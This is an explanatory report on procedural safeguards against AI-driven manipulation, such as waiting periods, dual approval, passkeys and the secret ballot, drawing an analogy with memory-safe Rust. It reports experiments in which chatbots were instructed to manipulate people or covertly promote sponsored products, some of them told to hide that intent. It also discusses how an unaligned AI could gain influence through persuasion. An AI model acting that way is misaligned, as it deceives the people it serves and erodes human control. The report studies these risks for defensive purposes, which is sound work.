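# Procedural safeguards against AI manipulation: what waiting periods, dual approval and similar rules can remove

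## How a persuasive message leads to harm, and where a procedure can stop it

Procedural safeguards against manipulation are rules that limit what one person can do alone or immediately. Consumer law in many countries lets a buyer cancel a contract signed on the doorstep. Many companies require two employees to authorise a large payment. These rules limit the damage a fooled person can do before somebody, perhaps the same person a week later, reviews the decision, but they don't make anyone harder to fool.

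Most rules like waiting periods and dual approval are older than modern AI, but they have a new use now that AI systems can hold fluent conversations and imitate a known face or voice. The hope behind that use comes from software engineering, where memory-safe languages make a whole class of errors impossible, so programmers no longer have to find and fix each one. It is an open question whether institutions can do the same for a class of manipulation, meaning every attempt that depends on the same step, whatever story the victim hears. The answer depends on how a message leads to harm.

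### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat it as influence that the target could in theory resist, unlike coercion, where a threat such as imminent violence leaves no real choice. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which instils a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but manipulation can also work without falsehood, for instance by playing on guilt.

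Manipulation and honest advice are hard to tell apart in practice, which is a problem for any safeguard that has to separate them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the injury to a person's autonomy when someone manipulates them, whether or not the manipulation has any further effect. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or act, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, a sound argument for a nutritious meal can lead to harm if the child who eats it has an allergy nobody in the conversation knows about. Procedural safeguards are aimed at outcomes, as is the EU's AI Act. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*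 that Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

In computer security, social engineering means manipulating a person into opening a protected system or account, for example by reading out a password or approving a payment. The victim is authorised to use the system and does so on the attacker's behalf, so the system records an ordinary authorised action and the attacker breaks no software.

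### Five steps from message to loss

Suppose a finance clerk answers a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the company's finance director, but software is generating the face and voice. The caller says that an acquisition closes this afternoon, that the seller has changed banks, and that the deal will collapse unless the money moves within the hour. In 2024 the engineering consultancy Arup lost $25 million after a similar call. The harm develops in five steps.

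1. **Contact.** The call connects and the clerk listens.
2. **Changed belief or feeling.** The clerk comes to believe that the director is speaking and the deal is real, or simply becomes afraid of being the one who ruined it. Either will do.
3. **Decision.** The clerk resolves to pay.
4. **Act.** The clerk enters the new account number and sends the money.
5. **Effect that cannot be undone.** The recipient moves the money on through other accounts, out of the bank's reach.

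A chain like this can break at any link, and some experimental evidence shows it breaking between belief and action. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a topic with the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one side, while others read cards that leaned the same way. The researchers then measured beliefs separately from behaviour, which they tested partly by asking participants to give up some of a cash bonus. In the finance task, the conversations changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and also made participants more willing to stake money on the result. In the health task, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the groups differed significantly on the belief measures but not detectably in their willingness to pay for a trial or consult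 an adviser. The sums were tiny and nobody was pressing for immediate payment, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a frightened clerk would stop before acting. It does show that success in changing either beliefs or behaviour does not guarantee success in changing the other, so the two need to be measured separately.

The path can also be slow. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) observe that successful scams are often slow. In "pig-butchering" fraud, for example, the scammer builds trust over many friendly exchanges before asking for anything. All that time goes into the second step, and the transfer at the end can still take seconds.

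### Four kinds of defence

**Restraining the persuader** comes before any contact with the target. El-Sayed and colleagues list measures that AI developers can take, including testing models for persuasive ability, instructing them to avoid manipulative tactics, and training classifiers to catch such tactics in their output. They consider the instructions easy to apply and worth using, but fragile. In a public-policy study, Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Even so, 8.8% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. The figure was 30.3% when the instructions called for such cues. These measures also depend on whoever runs the model, and the people who placed the call to the clerk have no reason to apply them.

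**Filtering messages** acts between contact and belief. A spam filter is a familiar example; for the clerk, it might be software that checks a video call for signs of forgery. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version, a browser tool that monitors a chatbot conversation and alerts the user to manipulative turns without blocking them. In the experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at scripted points. Without the tool, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. With alerts at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7%, a worthwhile reduction that still left them following more than half. Neither briefing people beforehand nor requiring them to type a response to each alert produced a significant reduction.

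**Changing the person** acts on belief and decision, through training, warnings or practice. The evidence is mixed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. All the participants then talked with a chatbot set up to shift their political views. The notice cut the shift by about 48%. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an AI system offered slanted completions of their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the slant, and warnings before or after the writing made no difference. Perhaps a warning helps people argue back against an identifiable opponent, and they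 have no such opponent when an AI system completes their own sentences, but neither study tested this explanation.

**Limiting what a persuaded person can do alone and at once** targets the last two steps, the act and its irreversible effect. Suppose the clerk's company holds every payment to a new account until a second employee has rung the finance director on a number already on file. Even if the original call was flawless and the clerk is entirely convinced, the money does not move. Waiting periods, rights of withdrawal, dual approval and the other procedural safeguards covered in this report are all defences of this kind.

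Schneier and Raghavan list procedures, approvals and escalation paths among the ordinary human defences against trickery, along with instinct and the habits of trust people learn from one another. They also mention a scammer who posed as a police officer in long phone calls to fast-food restaurants and talked managers into strip-searching their staff. A manager who has only learned a procedure can still be talked out of it, so the clerk's company is safer if its payment system will not release the money without the second employee's login.

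### Why the defence should not depend on noticing

Changing the person works only if the person recognises an attempt, or at least becomes wary in time. Relying on recognition is less dangerous than it sounds in computer security, because intrusions tend to come to light and defenders can then fix the flaw. In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, the mathematician Vincent Ginis and the open-knowledge advocate Sam Klein argue that "cyberattacks eventually become visible," while attacks on cognition often stay hidden even in hindsight. A person whose belief has shifted usually constructs a justification afterwards, if they notice anything at all.

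Experiments support them, at least for small decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of those shoppers reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people picked a sponsored title (40.7%), but fewer also noticed bias (14.6%). With a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant difference from the unlabelled chatbot.

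A sceptical attitude may not help much. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI-written summaries of user reviews, said they trusted the reviews more than the summaries, but were often influenced by the summaries, even ones they had marked as unhelpful. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative turns. The alerts that lowered compliance did not make people flag more or report greater awareness, so resisting manipulation may be partly separate from recognising it. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Science News that few people realise when a chatbot is pushing them to think a certain way (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

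None of these participants was about to wire away a company's money. Victims of theft usually find out, unlike people nudged towards a novel. The clerk may learn the truth the next morning, when the real director asks about the missing funds, but by then the fifth step is complete. People whose opinions have been manipulated may never notice. A hold on the payment protects the money in the meantime, whether or not anyone suspects anything.

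A second advantage is that acts are easier to specify than beliefs. Ginis and Klein point out that software has an intended function and human thought does not, which makes it unclear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. A company can write down which payments need a second signature, but not what its clerk ought to believe about an acquisition. The signature rule then applies to all such payment requests, so it delays honest ones as well as dishonest ones.

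### The main limit: a procedure guards acts, not beliefs

The clerk still believes the caller after the company blocks the transfer. No approval rule affects the second step, so the process harm that El-Sayed and colleagues describe has already happened. In many of the cases that worry people most, there is little other harm for a procedure to prevent. A voter who has come to despise a minority, or a lonely person whom a chatbot has turned against their friends, may never take one distinct action that a bank or an employer could delay for a day.

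People who still believe a manipulative message can also try to get around the procedure. A convinced clerk can plead with the second approver, who now hears the fraudster's story from a trusted colleague. The clerk can also split the payment into sums too small to need approval, or find another route the rule doesn't cover. How much a safeguard achieves therefore depends on how many ways the harm can still happen without the act it controls.

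### Persuasion and the strategy-stealing assumption

The same problem matters on a much larger scale in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. If that holds, people with aligned AI who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence, since they can copy whatever works. Christiano regarded this as a useful approximation and listed ways it might fail, including persuasion. An AI that serves whatever its user wants can be attacked by changing what the user wants. Attacking may also be easier than defending, because a manipulator can check whether the target complied and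 adjust, while a defender has no comparably simple test for telling manipulation apart from useful argument. Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially when unaligned systems are around to exploit human error. People could protect themselves by refusing contact with anyone who might be a mouthpiece for such a system, but few would accept living that way. Requiring a second person to approve any handover of money, computers or authority would be much less of a burden. It would slow a sudden capture of resources, but it would not slow a change in people's values that took years.

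## What memory-safe languages remove, and how

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has reserved and not yet released. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, programmers have to ensure this themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust handle most of it automatically. Rust is the best comparison for institutions because it can do the same low-level jobs as C and C++, and because Google has published years of data on what changed when its Android engineers adopted it.

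### Two ways to corrupt memory

Suppose a C program stores a user's name in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory that holds 8 bytes, or 8 letters. The next 4 bytes hold a number that is 0 for an ordinary user and any other value for an administrator. The program copies the user's input into the buffer without checking the input's length.

| What the user types | Bytes 1–8 (name) | Bytes 9–12 (administrator?) |
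|---|---|---|
| ANNA | ANNA | 0 |
| AAAAAAAABBBB | AAAAAAAA | BBBB |

In the second row, the program has written 12 bytes into a space for 8, and the last four have overwritten the administrator number. This is a buffer overflow. Memory doesn't record whether a byte is a letter or part of a number, so the program reads BBBB as 1,111,638,594. Because that isn't 0, the visitor is now an administrator. Attackers often try to overwrite something more valuable than a flag, such as a stored address that determines which instructions run next.

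A use-after-free happens when a program gives memory back to the system but keeps a pointer (a stored address) to it and later uses that pointer to access the memory. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker chose.

### Fixing one bug or ruling out the pattern

A programmer who finds the overflow can add a line that rejects names longer than 8 bytes, but this protects only the one buffer. In a 2024 post on its security blog, Google sorted the industry's efforts into generations. Companies first patched flaws as they were discovered. They later added protections that make flaws harder to exploit, and then tools that look for flaws in advance, such as fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. All of this made software safer, but programmers could still write new overflows.

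Bug hunting also misses flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that there are papers on how to fuzz such libraries. The flaw had been exploitable for 16 years when an AI model from Anthropic found it.

Rust changes what programmers can write in the first place. It stops the overflow with a check that happens while the program runs. The same program in Rust would work like this:

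1. The buffer carries its length, 8, along with its address, so nobody has to remember the length or store it separately.
2. Before the program writes to a position in the buffer, it compares the position with the length. The programmer doesn't have to write this comparison, because it comes with the language.
3. If the position lies beyond the end, the program panics, which means that it stops in an orderly way before the write happens.

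An attacker who types 12 letters can perhaps crash the program, but no letter reaches the administrator number.

Use-after-free needs a different remedy, because the address was perfectly good when the program first stored it. Here Rust relies on rules that the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, applies in advance. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, summarise the rules, which come down to three:

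1. Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the owner releases the value's memory.
2. Other code can borrow the value through references. There can be many references that only read the value, or a single one that can change it, but not both at once.
3. No reference may outlast the value it refers to.

The borrow checker, part of the Rust compiler, follows every reference through the source code and rejects the program if it cannot establish that the rules hold. Suppose a function hands out a reference to a customer's name and then releases the customer record while other code still holds the reference. A C compiler will often accept that. The Rust compiler reports an error instead of producing a program that could be attacked. It also rejects some programs that would have run without trouble, because it cannot establish that they follow the rules.

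### What happened in Android

Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, around the time the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Google reported that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for the whole of 2024, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

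The team did this without rewriting most of the old C and C++. Flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the old ones. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once new code began adding fewer memory-safety flaws, the total fell, even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages.

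Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. By November 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. An estimate from a single case is uncertain, and people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++. But even if engineers had missed 99 others in the Rust code, the density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

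Rust didn't slow the engineers down, either. They rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers but didn't assign the languages at random, so part of the gap may come from which jobs people chose to do in Rust. Speed matters because people under pressure look for ways around a safeguard that slows them down. Few institutional procedures can add protection without adding delay, and a waiting period is slow by design.

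### Escape hatches, and a near-miss

The compiler can't check some necessary operations. An operating system has to write to particular hardware addresses, and many Rust programs call older libraries written in C. For these jobs, programmers can mark a block of code with the keyword `unsafe`. Inside that block they may follow raw pointers and call functions whose safety the compiler can't verify, though most of the other checks stay on. The keyword is an escape hatch, a permitted way around a safeguard. Institutions have escape hatches too, such as a bank's list of payees exempt from a payment hold.

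About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and the one near-miss came from unsafe Rust. CrabbyAVIF, a component that decodes AVIF images, contained a buffer overflow that could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google caught it before any public release but still assigned it a public vulnerability identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get priority.

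A second layer of defence would have made the overflow harmless on most phones anyway. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch. A write that runs off the end of the buffer hits a guard page, and the program crashes before it can corrupt anything. Vander Stoep writes that this always made the flaw impossible to exploit. The crash also helped engineers notice the bug, although their crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause. Phone makers can still ship Android without Scudo, so Google fixed the code as well.

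Scudo helped because it did not rely on any assumption made by the programmer who wrote the unsafe code. A second approver gives much weaker protection when both approvers trust the same phone call.

### What AI bug-finders discovered in 2026

AI bug searches in 2026 suggest that the escape hatches matter more than one near-miss in 5 million lines might imply. Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 19 widely used Rust packages, most of which wrap a C or C++ library in an interface that is meant to be safe however anyone calls it. At a median cost of $42 per audit, the agents found 213 cases of undefined behaviour, meaning operations after which the language guarantees nothing about what a program does. A program with no unsafe code of its own can trigger 191 of them.

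One of these bugs was in ssh2, a Rust wrapper around a C library for secure remote connections. One of its functions returned text stored in a buffer owned by the C library, and calling the function again freed that buffer. The wrapper's types did not encode this, so the borrow checker accepted a program that called the function twice and then printed the first text. The program had a use-after-free even though its first line forbade unsafe code.

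Not all of the 213 cases offer a way into running systems, because many need a program that uses a package in a way its authors never expected. The researchers also deliberately looked where Rust meets C, where such bugs are likely. But the guarantee is supposed to cover unexpected uses too, and one faulty wrapper voids it for every program that relies on that wrapper. The bugs are also real. Of the 78 that Momeu and Sen reported, maintainers had fixed 24 and rejected none.

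Even Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program uses, had memory safety bugs. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI scanner, including some that entirely safe code can trigger. Bae traces them to unsafe code whose programmers wrongly assumed that other code would not panic halfway through, that users would supply correct components, or that the underlying system would work correctly. Carlini and colleagues report a memory corruption bug in an unsafe operation of a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart. The AI model that found the bug could not turn it into a working attack.

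In all these cases the compiler's rules held where the compiler could apply them, and the errors came from code that a programmer had wrongly guaranteed was safe. Reviewers can therefore start with the unsafe blocks and the wrappers around them, whereas in C any line that accesses memory could contain the error.

### What memory safety leaves alone

Most ways of breaking into a computer do not require corrupting memory. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, switched in 2025 to a Rust rewrite of its basic file-handling commands and commissioned an outside security audit. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues over two rounds. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, published 44 of them as vulnerabilities, and corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* goes through these and finds no buffer overflows or use-after-frees. The older C versions of the commands have had several memory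 bugs in recent years, though the auditors may have missed some in the Rust versions.

The largest group of flaws involved a gap between two steps. In one case, a program that installs files deleted the old file and then created a new one under the same name. Between those steps, an attacker could use that name for a link to the system's password file, and the program would overwrite the password file. Rust's types describe what is in a program's memory, so they can't rule out somebody else changing the disk between two instructions.

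*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) concludes that Rust "removes many memory-safety bugs, but not security bugs." Its AI-assisted search of Rust projects produced 63 confirmed findings, including crashes on malicious input, ordinary logic errors and some cases where a miscalculated number reached unsafe code.

Memory-safe languages also don't stop attacks in which the software works as intended. A bug-free login page written in Rust will accept a stolen password because the password is correct. The finance clerk's transfer would also have gone through a payment system with no memory errors.

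### Five conditions for removing a class

Rust's record suggests a way to tell whether a safeguard removes a class of harm or only makes it rarer. The five conditions below are an inference from the results of the engineers cited above, who were writing about software and proposed no test for institutions.

1. **The class is a matter of mechanism, not content.** A bounds check compares two numbers and takes no account of what the 12 letters spell, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing better letters. A hold on all payments to new accounts likewise takes no account of the caller's story. A rule against "suspicious" requests depends on content, and a more convincing story gets past it.

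2. **The rule applies by default, and the target cannot waive it on the spot.** C programmers have always been able to check lengths by hand, and they sometimes forget. A Rust programmer can waive some of the rules by typing `unsafe`, but does so at a desk, long before any attack. The attacker then faces a finished program and can't talk it into an exception. With manipulation, the person who might waive the rule is the person under attack. If the clerk can lift a payment hold with one click, the fraudster only has to add "and click the button" to the script.

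3. **The rule covers every path to the harm.** Ubuntu's new delete command refused to delete the current folder when a user typed its usual short name, a single dot. When the user typed the dot followed by a slash, which means the same thing, the command deleted the folder's contents. Momeu and Sen's definition of a safe function is correspondingly strict: it must be safe for every input the compiler accepts, in every order of calls. For a company, the paths to cover include the payroll system and gift cards as well as split payments.

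4. **Escape hatches are few and visible, and somebody reviews them.** Because each unsafe block carries a keyword, a single search command can list them all. Bun (2026), a project that makes a tool for running JavaScript programs, counted 13,365 in a Rust version of its code that it had not yet released, and estimated that about 9,300 could go. Programmers customarily write a comment beside each block explaining why it is safe, which gives reviewers something definite to check. There was such a comment in the Linux kernel's Rust code at the unsafe operation behind a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of two tasks) recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025). Reviewing can go further than reading: Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, describe a large campaign to check that library's unsafe code with mathematical proofs. An institution that can't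 produce a list of its exemptions is a long way from any of this.

5. **The failure that replaces the harm is tolerable.** Rust turns a possible takeover into a crash, which is usually a good trade. It was an expensive one in November 2025, when a file inside the network company Cloudflare grew past a limit, a Rust program panicked, and Cloudflare's network began failing to deliver traffic. Willison (2025) quotes the line of the company's account in which the panic appears. The equivalent for a payment rule is a refused or late payment. Most suppliers can wait a day for their money, but a family paying for emergency surgery abroad may not be able to.

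A safeguard that meets all five conditions removes the whole class of problem it targets. One that fails some of them can still be well worth having, but a determined attacker will look for where it fails, and an AI system can make that search easy. Rust meets the conditions fully only where the unsafe code a program depends on follows the safety rules the compiler cannot check. The ssh2 bug shows that a path can go uncovered even when the program itself contains no unsafe code.

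The conditions also don't cover how large or important a class is. A rule could meet all of them and stop only a kind of payment that fraudsters rarely ask for. Attackers who can no longer exploit an overflow in Android can still send its users a convincing text message.

### There is no compiler for advice

The comparison with software has an important limit, because "no reference may outlast the value it refers to" is a formal property. Whether a program has it depends on the program and the definition of the language, and the compiler can enforce it by accepting only programs that it can show to be safe. Google describes this in its post as the advantage of the approach, because engineers can make "strong assertions about the code's properties" without having to extrapolate from past performance.

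Software is good at recognising the memory errors that do get through. Carlini and colleagues checked suspected bugs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects forbidden memory accesses as a program runs. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier AI model, and all 112 were real.

Nothing comparable exists for persuasion. "Sell your shares before Friday" is good advice from an honest adviser who expects the price to fall, but manipulation from someone who expects it to rise and wants to buy the shares cheaply. The difference is in the speaker's purpose and knowledge, which don't appear in the message. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about some cases, such as the fitness coach's mix of facts and shaming.

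A cautious filter can't make up for the missing property, either. The borrow checker can reject some harmless programs without much harm, because programmers can nearly always write the same thing another way. A filter that blocked every message it couldn't prove honest would block most advice, most advertising and nearly all political speech.

Manipulation in a message lacks a definition that software can check, but the act the message leads to can have one. Payment software can check whether the company has paid an account before, whether the amount is above $10,000 and whether a second employee has approved the payment, without determining who is telling the truth. A procedure meant to remove a class of manipulation therefore has to apply its rule to an act, such as a payment.

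## Phishing-resistant logins and the secret ballot

Security keys and the secret ballot each come close to removing a whole class of attack by setting rules for how people log in or vote, without making people any harder to fool or frighten. A security key stops a fake website from collecting a login that works. The secret ballot stops someone who bribes or threatens a voter from finding out how that person voted.

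### How a fake login page beats a typed code

Phishing uses fake messages or websites to get people to hand over their logins. In July 2022, attackers texted at least 76 Cloudflare employees in under a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's login page. According to Cloudflare (2022), the attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for the company's monitoring to have caught it.

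Many companies require a six-digit code on top of the password. The fake page could get past that too:

1. The employee types a username and password into the fake page.
2. The page forwards them at once to the attackers, who enter them on the real login page.
3. The real page asks for a code. The employee reads it from a phone and types it into the fake page.
4. The attackers enter the code before it expires, and they are in.

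The code offers no protection here because it works for anyone who types it. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore does not accept typed codes as phishing-resistant in its July 2025 digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63-4).

### How a security key ties the login to the real site

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly. A passkey is the same kind of credential, usually stored on a phone or laptop and often copied between a person's devices through the cloud. Both rely on a standard for browsers and websites, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), which works in two stages.

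Registration happens once for each site:

1. The user visits the real site and asks to add a passkey.
2. The device creates two linked numbers. The private key stays under the protection of the device or the user's password manager, and the public key goes to the site.
3. The device stores the private key together with the site's domain, the main part of its web address.

After that, each login runs like this:

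1. The site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser checks the address of the page it is actually displaying and passes on the request only if the page belongs to the domain it names.
3. The device looks for a private key stored under that domain.
4. The user approves with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
5. The device signs the challenge. Only the private key can produce this signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
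6. The site checks the signature and lets the user in.

If the page is fake, the attackers can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and forward it, but the browser uses the fake page's address, and the device holds no key for that address. The fake page can't request the real site's key either, because the browser blocks requests for a domain the page doesn't belong to. Even if the user is completely convinced and presses every button, the attackers get no signature they can use, and the user has no code to read out over the phone.

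NIST defines phishing resistance as preventing the disclosure of usable logins to an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. The definition applies no matter how that person ended up on a fake site.

Three Cloudflare employees fell for the message and typed in their passwords. The attackers tried the passwords, which were correct, but could not get past the security key that Cloudflare required for every application. Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. The two companies surely differed in more than their keys, and Cloudflare sells security products, but its login records show unusually clearly that the key requirement blocked the attackers after the deception had worked.

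### Google's experience and current adoption

Google began requiring security keys for all its staff in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees since then. This was the company's own statement, with no comparison group or count of attempts. *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (Sophos News, 2018) added that attackers may still have deceived some employees. That is quite likely, given what happened at Cloudflare, and if so, it makes the record more impressive, if anything.

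Passkeys have since spread well beyond technology companies. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind them, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In a survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, reported in FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account. Use lags behind adoption. At the large services covered by FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 36% of accounts had a passkey and 26% of sign-ins used one.

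Those services also reported that logging in with a passkey took 73% less time and succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for other methods. The FIDO Alliance has an interest in good news about passkeys, but if the figures are even roughly right, passkeys are a rare safeguard that saves users time, so people have little reason to bypass them.

### The ways around a passkey

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) conclude in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* that the phishing resistance of passkeys largely holds, because the protocol attacks they examined require an infected device or physical proximity to the victim. Attackers can get in more easily by bypassing the passkey.

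A passkey doesn't stop phishing if the account also accepts a password, because a fake site can ask for the password instead. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) scanned the 100,000 most popular websites and found passkey support at 20% of the top 100 but only 6.9% of those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. Sites that had passkeys mostly offered them alongside passwords. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 organisations, 68% had introduced passkeys for staff or were doing so, yet at 57% employees still signed in mainly by a method open to phishing. The Alliance promotes passkeys, so it had no reason to exaggerate the 57% figure.

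People who lose a phone or security key need another way into their accounts, and *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) calls recovery one of the most controversial aspects of passkeys. A credential stored on only one device is lost with that device. Copying it through the cloud makes a lockout less likely, but the cloud account then needs protection too. NIST does not allow copyable keys at its highest level of assurance.

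Phishing an employee no longer works when logins are phishing-resistant, but an attacker might still fool the help desk into believing that the employee has lost a key. Of the organisations in the FIDO Alliance's survey that were confident about recovery, 51% relied on an administrative process and 40% on a manager or colleague vouching for the employee. A caller with a convincing story, and perhaps an imitation of the employee's voice, can try to persuade whoever has to judge the claim.

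Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack*, criticises NIST's guidelines for letting a user add a strong login method during a session that began with a weak one. An attacker with a stolen password could then register their own key, and the strong login would protect the attacker's access.

An organisation can limit all of these paths, for example by giving each employee two keys and switching off passwords, but it will still need some form of account recovery.

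### Why a vote buyer needs proof

The secret ballot is much older than the security key, but it works in a similar way. Buying or forcing a vote takes four steps:

1. Someone offers the voter money, or threatens to take away a job or a home.
2. The voter votes.
3. The buyer checks how the person voted.
4. The buyer pays up or carries out the threat.

A secret ballot removes the third step. The voter can take the money and vote for somebody else, and a buyer who expects this has little reason to pay. A threat also loses its force, because the person making it can't tell who disobeyed.

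The secret ballot protects the vote without anyone having to decide which attempts to influence voters are legitimate. That makes it a useful test of the idea behind procedural safeguards, even though the bribes and threats it guards against aren't manipulation.

Officially secret ballots have often not been secret in practice. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) collects examples from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. German parties printed their own ballots, and a poor man could often get only the one for the local landowner's candidate. In France before 1913, ballots differed subtly in thickness, colour and size, so officials could work out how someone had voted and tell the person's landlord. The remedy was the Australian ballot, first used in Australia in 1856. The government prints a single paper that lists every option, so all voters put the same paper in the box.

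### Chile's reform of 1958

Chile introduced such a ballot on 31 May 1958. Until then, each party had issued its own ballot papers, and anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for a Socialist ballot. On the large estates, many workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on the landlord's property under long-term arrangements. They were generally better off than migrant labourers, so the threat of eviction was serious. Landlords registered their workers to vote, taught them to sign their names because the law required literacy, and went with them to the polls.

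If landlords controlled these votes, the right-wing parties they favoured should have done especially well before 1958 in places with many *inquilinos*, and lost that advantage afterwards. Baland and Robinson tested this with election results and agricultural censuses from 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They split the municipalities at the median, where *inquilinos* equalled about 13% of registered voters, and compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965.

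| Average right-wing vote | 1957 | 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with many *inquilinos* | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 pp |
| Municipalities with few *inquilinos* | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 pp |
| Gap | 17.0 pp | 2.9 pp | −14.1 pp |

They then compared each municipality with itself over time. In 1957, the right won about 6 percentage points more of the vote in municipalities where the share of *inquilinos* was one standard deviation higher. This link was equally strong in 1949 and 1953, weakened in 1961, at the first parliamentary election after the reform, and had vanished by 1965. If landlords' influence had been declining slowly, the link would probably have weakened before the 1958 reform.

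Nobody can observe individual votes, so the study estimates how *inquilinos* voted from municipal totals. The average number of votes cast in a municipality rose from 2,876 to 7,248, and some estimates lose statistical significance if all the growth in registration is assumed to have come from other groups. The right also lost ground everywhere as the Christian Democrats rose. If it had lost half its support across the country, as it did where *inquilinos* were few, its share in the other municipalities would have fallen to about 24%, and the gap would have shrunk by half even without the secret ballot. Its share there actually fell to 18.8%, so the general decline probably explains only part of the change.

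Land prices offer a separate check. If an estate came with its workers' votes, buyers should have paid extra for it until the votes became secret. In a follow-up paper, Baland and Robinson estimate that political benefits made up 25% of the value of Chilean land before 1958. According to the abstract of the published version, which Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in areas where these ties between landlords and workers predominated.

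### How secrecy can leak

The Australian ballot depends on the polling booth to keep votes secret. A person who votes by post can fill in the ballot while a relative, an employer or a party worker watches, and the onlooker can then post it. There are good reasons to allow this exception, since some voters are ill, disabled or abroad. Estonia limits the same risk in online voting by letting people vote again and counting only their last vote, so an onlooker can't be sure that the vote they watched will count.

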